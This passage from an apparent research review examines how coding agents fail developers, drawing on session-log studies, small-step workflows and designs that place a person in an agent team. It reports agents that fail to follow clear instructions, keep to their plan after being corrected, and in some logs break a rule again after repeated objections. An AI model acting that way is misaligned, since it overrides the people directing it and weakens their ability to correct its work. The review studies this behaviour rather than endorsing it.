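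In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. A language model attributed 36.5% of these episodes to the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction and 15.4% to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction. It could not determine the cause of another 26.9%. The model agreed with human experts on the cause only 72% of the time, so these shares are rough, but they suggest that a more complete request would have prevented only a minority of the episodes.

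#### What the figures on failed corrections mean

This study is also the main source of real-use data for Brinsa's *Fact Brief* (November 2026), an article about agents that ignore their users. Brinsa quotes the study's finding that 91.49% of the visibly resolved episodes ended after the developer pushed back, while agents corrected themselves in 2.99%.

The percentages cover only the 1,504 episodes (9.33%) whose resolution was visible in the log. Tang and colleagues also counted an episode only if a developer had objected. This excluded mistakes that an agent fixed itself before anyone complained, so a low share of self-correction was almost inevitable.

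The figures also don't measure how often a correction fails. The outcome of the other 90.67% of episodes is unknown, partly because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. Brinsa acknowledges that the evidence that agents keep to their plan after a correction comes from laboratory tasks and simulated users. Some agents in the logs broke a rule again after repeated objections, but nobody has measured how common this is in real work.

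The model reads a correction after the mistaken edits and the reasoning behind them, and this earlier text can still influence what it does. The harness may later drop the correction when it shortens the history, and the correction doesn't automatically carry over to the next session. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with at least one such episode, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% otherwise. Difficult projects could also produce this pattern. Either way, a developer who keeps making the same correction should put it in the instruction file.

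#### Working in small steps

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use the agent in the code editor Cursor on 33 open issues, all in projects the developers had contributed to before. They resolved about half of the issues. Developers who gave the agent one part of the problem at a time succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole issue. Those who worked with the agent to revise its output also did better than those who didn't.

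Working in steps gives a person more chances to catch a misreading before the agent builds on it. But the developers chose their own methods. The more skilled ones may have preferred small steps, or the easier issues may have been simpler to divide. The agent also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than current models. A new experiment could assign the method at random and use a model that handles long tasks well.

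### A person among the agents

In a team of agents, a person could take one of the roles. *SPOQ* (2026) proposes a design called Human-as-an-Agent, in which a specialist helps plan the work and checks the plan, and the agents can ask for help when stuck. AppLooper similarly involves an application's owner throughout development. In *AgentForge* (2026), a learner takes over one agent's role while AI agents fill the others, but the purpose is to teach software engineering.

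There appears to be no published controlled test of whether including a person in the discussion makes a team less sensitive to its prompts. Including a person could plausibly help when the first agent's summary omits a requirement, such as that a list must keep its order, because someone who knows the requirement could restore it before the coder starts. Agents relying on the faulty summary could still outvote that person, so the team should treat the requirement as a fact rather than vote on it.

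A fair test would give the team several wordings of each request, all containing the same facts, and compare the gap in results between the best and worst wordings with and without a person involved. It would also need a condition in which the person adds the same information to the request at the start and then leaves. Otherwise, a benefit from the extra facts could be mistaken for a benefit from the discussion. Even with only 20 tasks and four wordings of each, the discussions alone would take 80 sessions, and no participant could see the same task twice, because they would remember it.

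### A person's message is also a prompt

One objection is that all four forms of involvement only add more text to the prompt, and an agent that misreads a request can also misread the reply. Involvement could increase sensitivity to wording if the phrasing of a request affects whether the agent asks a question.

In a hypothetical example, an agent succeeds 60% of the time with phrasing A and 40% with phrasing B, but 70% with either one after asking a question and getting an answer.

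| How often the agent asks | Phrasing A | Phrasing B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| In 80% of runs with either phrasing | 68% | 64% | 4 points |
| In 80% of runs with A and 20% with B | 68% | 46% | 22 points |

Average success rises in both cases with questions, but the gap between the two phrasings closes only if the agent asks about equally often with either one. *Ambig-SWE* found that the wording of the standing instructions strongly affected whether agents asked, so the last row is a realistic concern.

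The best reply to the objection is that a person can add information that rewording can't. Edwards and Schuster's agent recovered almost all its lost success because the answers supplied facts that the shortened descriptions lacked. A person can also judge what the agent produces instead of describing the task again. A developer who sees "merge the two entries" in a plan can reject it without rephrasing the original bug report. If the agent misunderstands the rejection, the developer will be able to see that in the next plan.

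The wording of a user's answer also matters less when the agent asks a narrow question. In an example from *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), a user wanted a program to "organize" a list. CodeLlama-70B assumed an order and wrote the code. GPT-5 Coder asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, whether the order should be ascending or descending. The user can answer the second part in one word, which leaves the agent little to misread.
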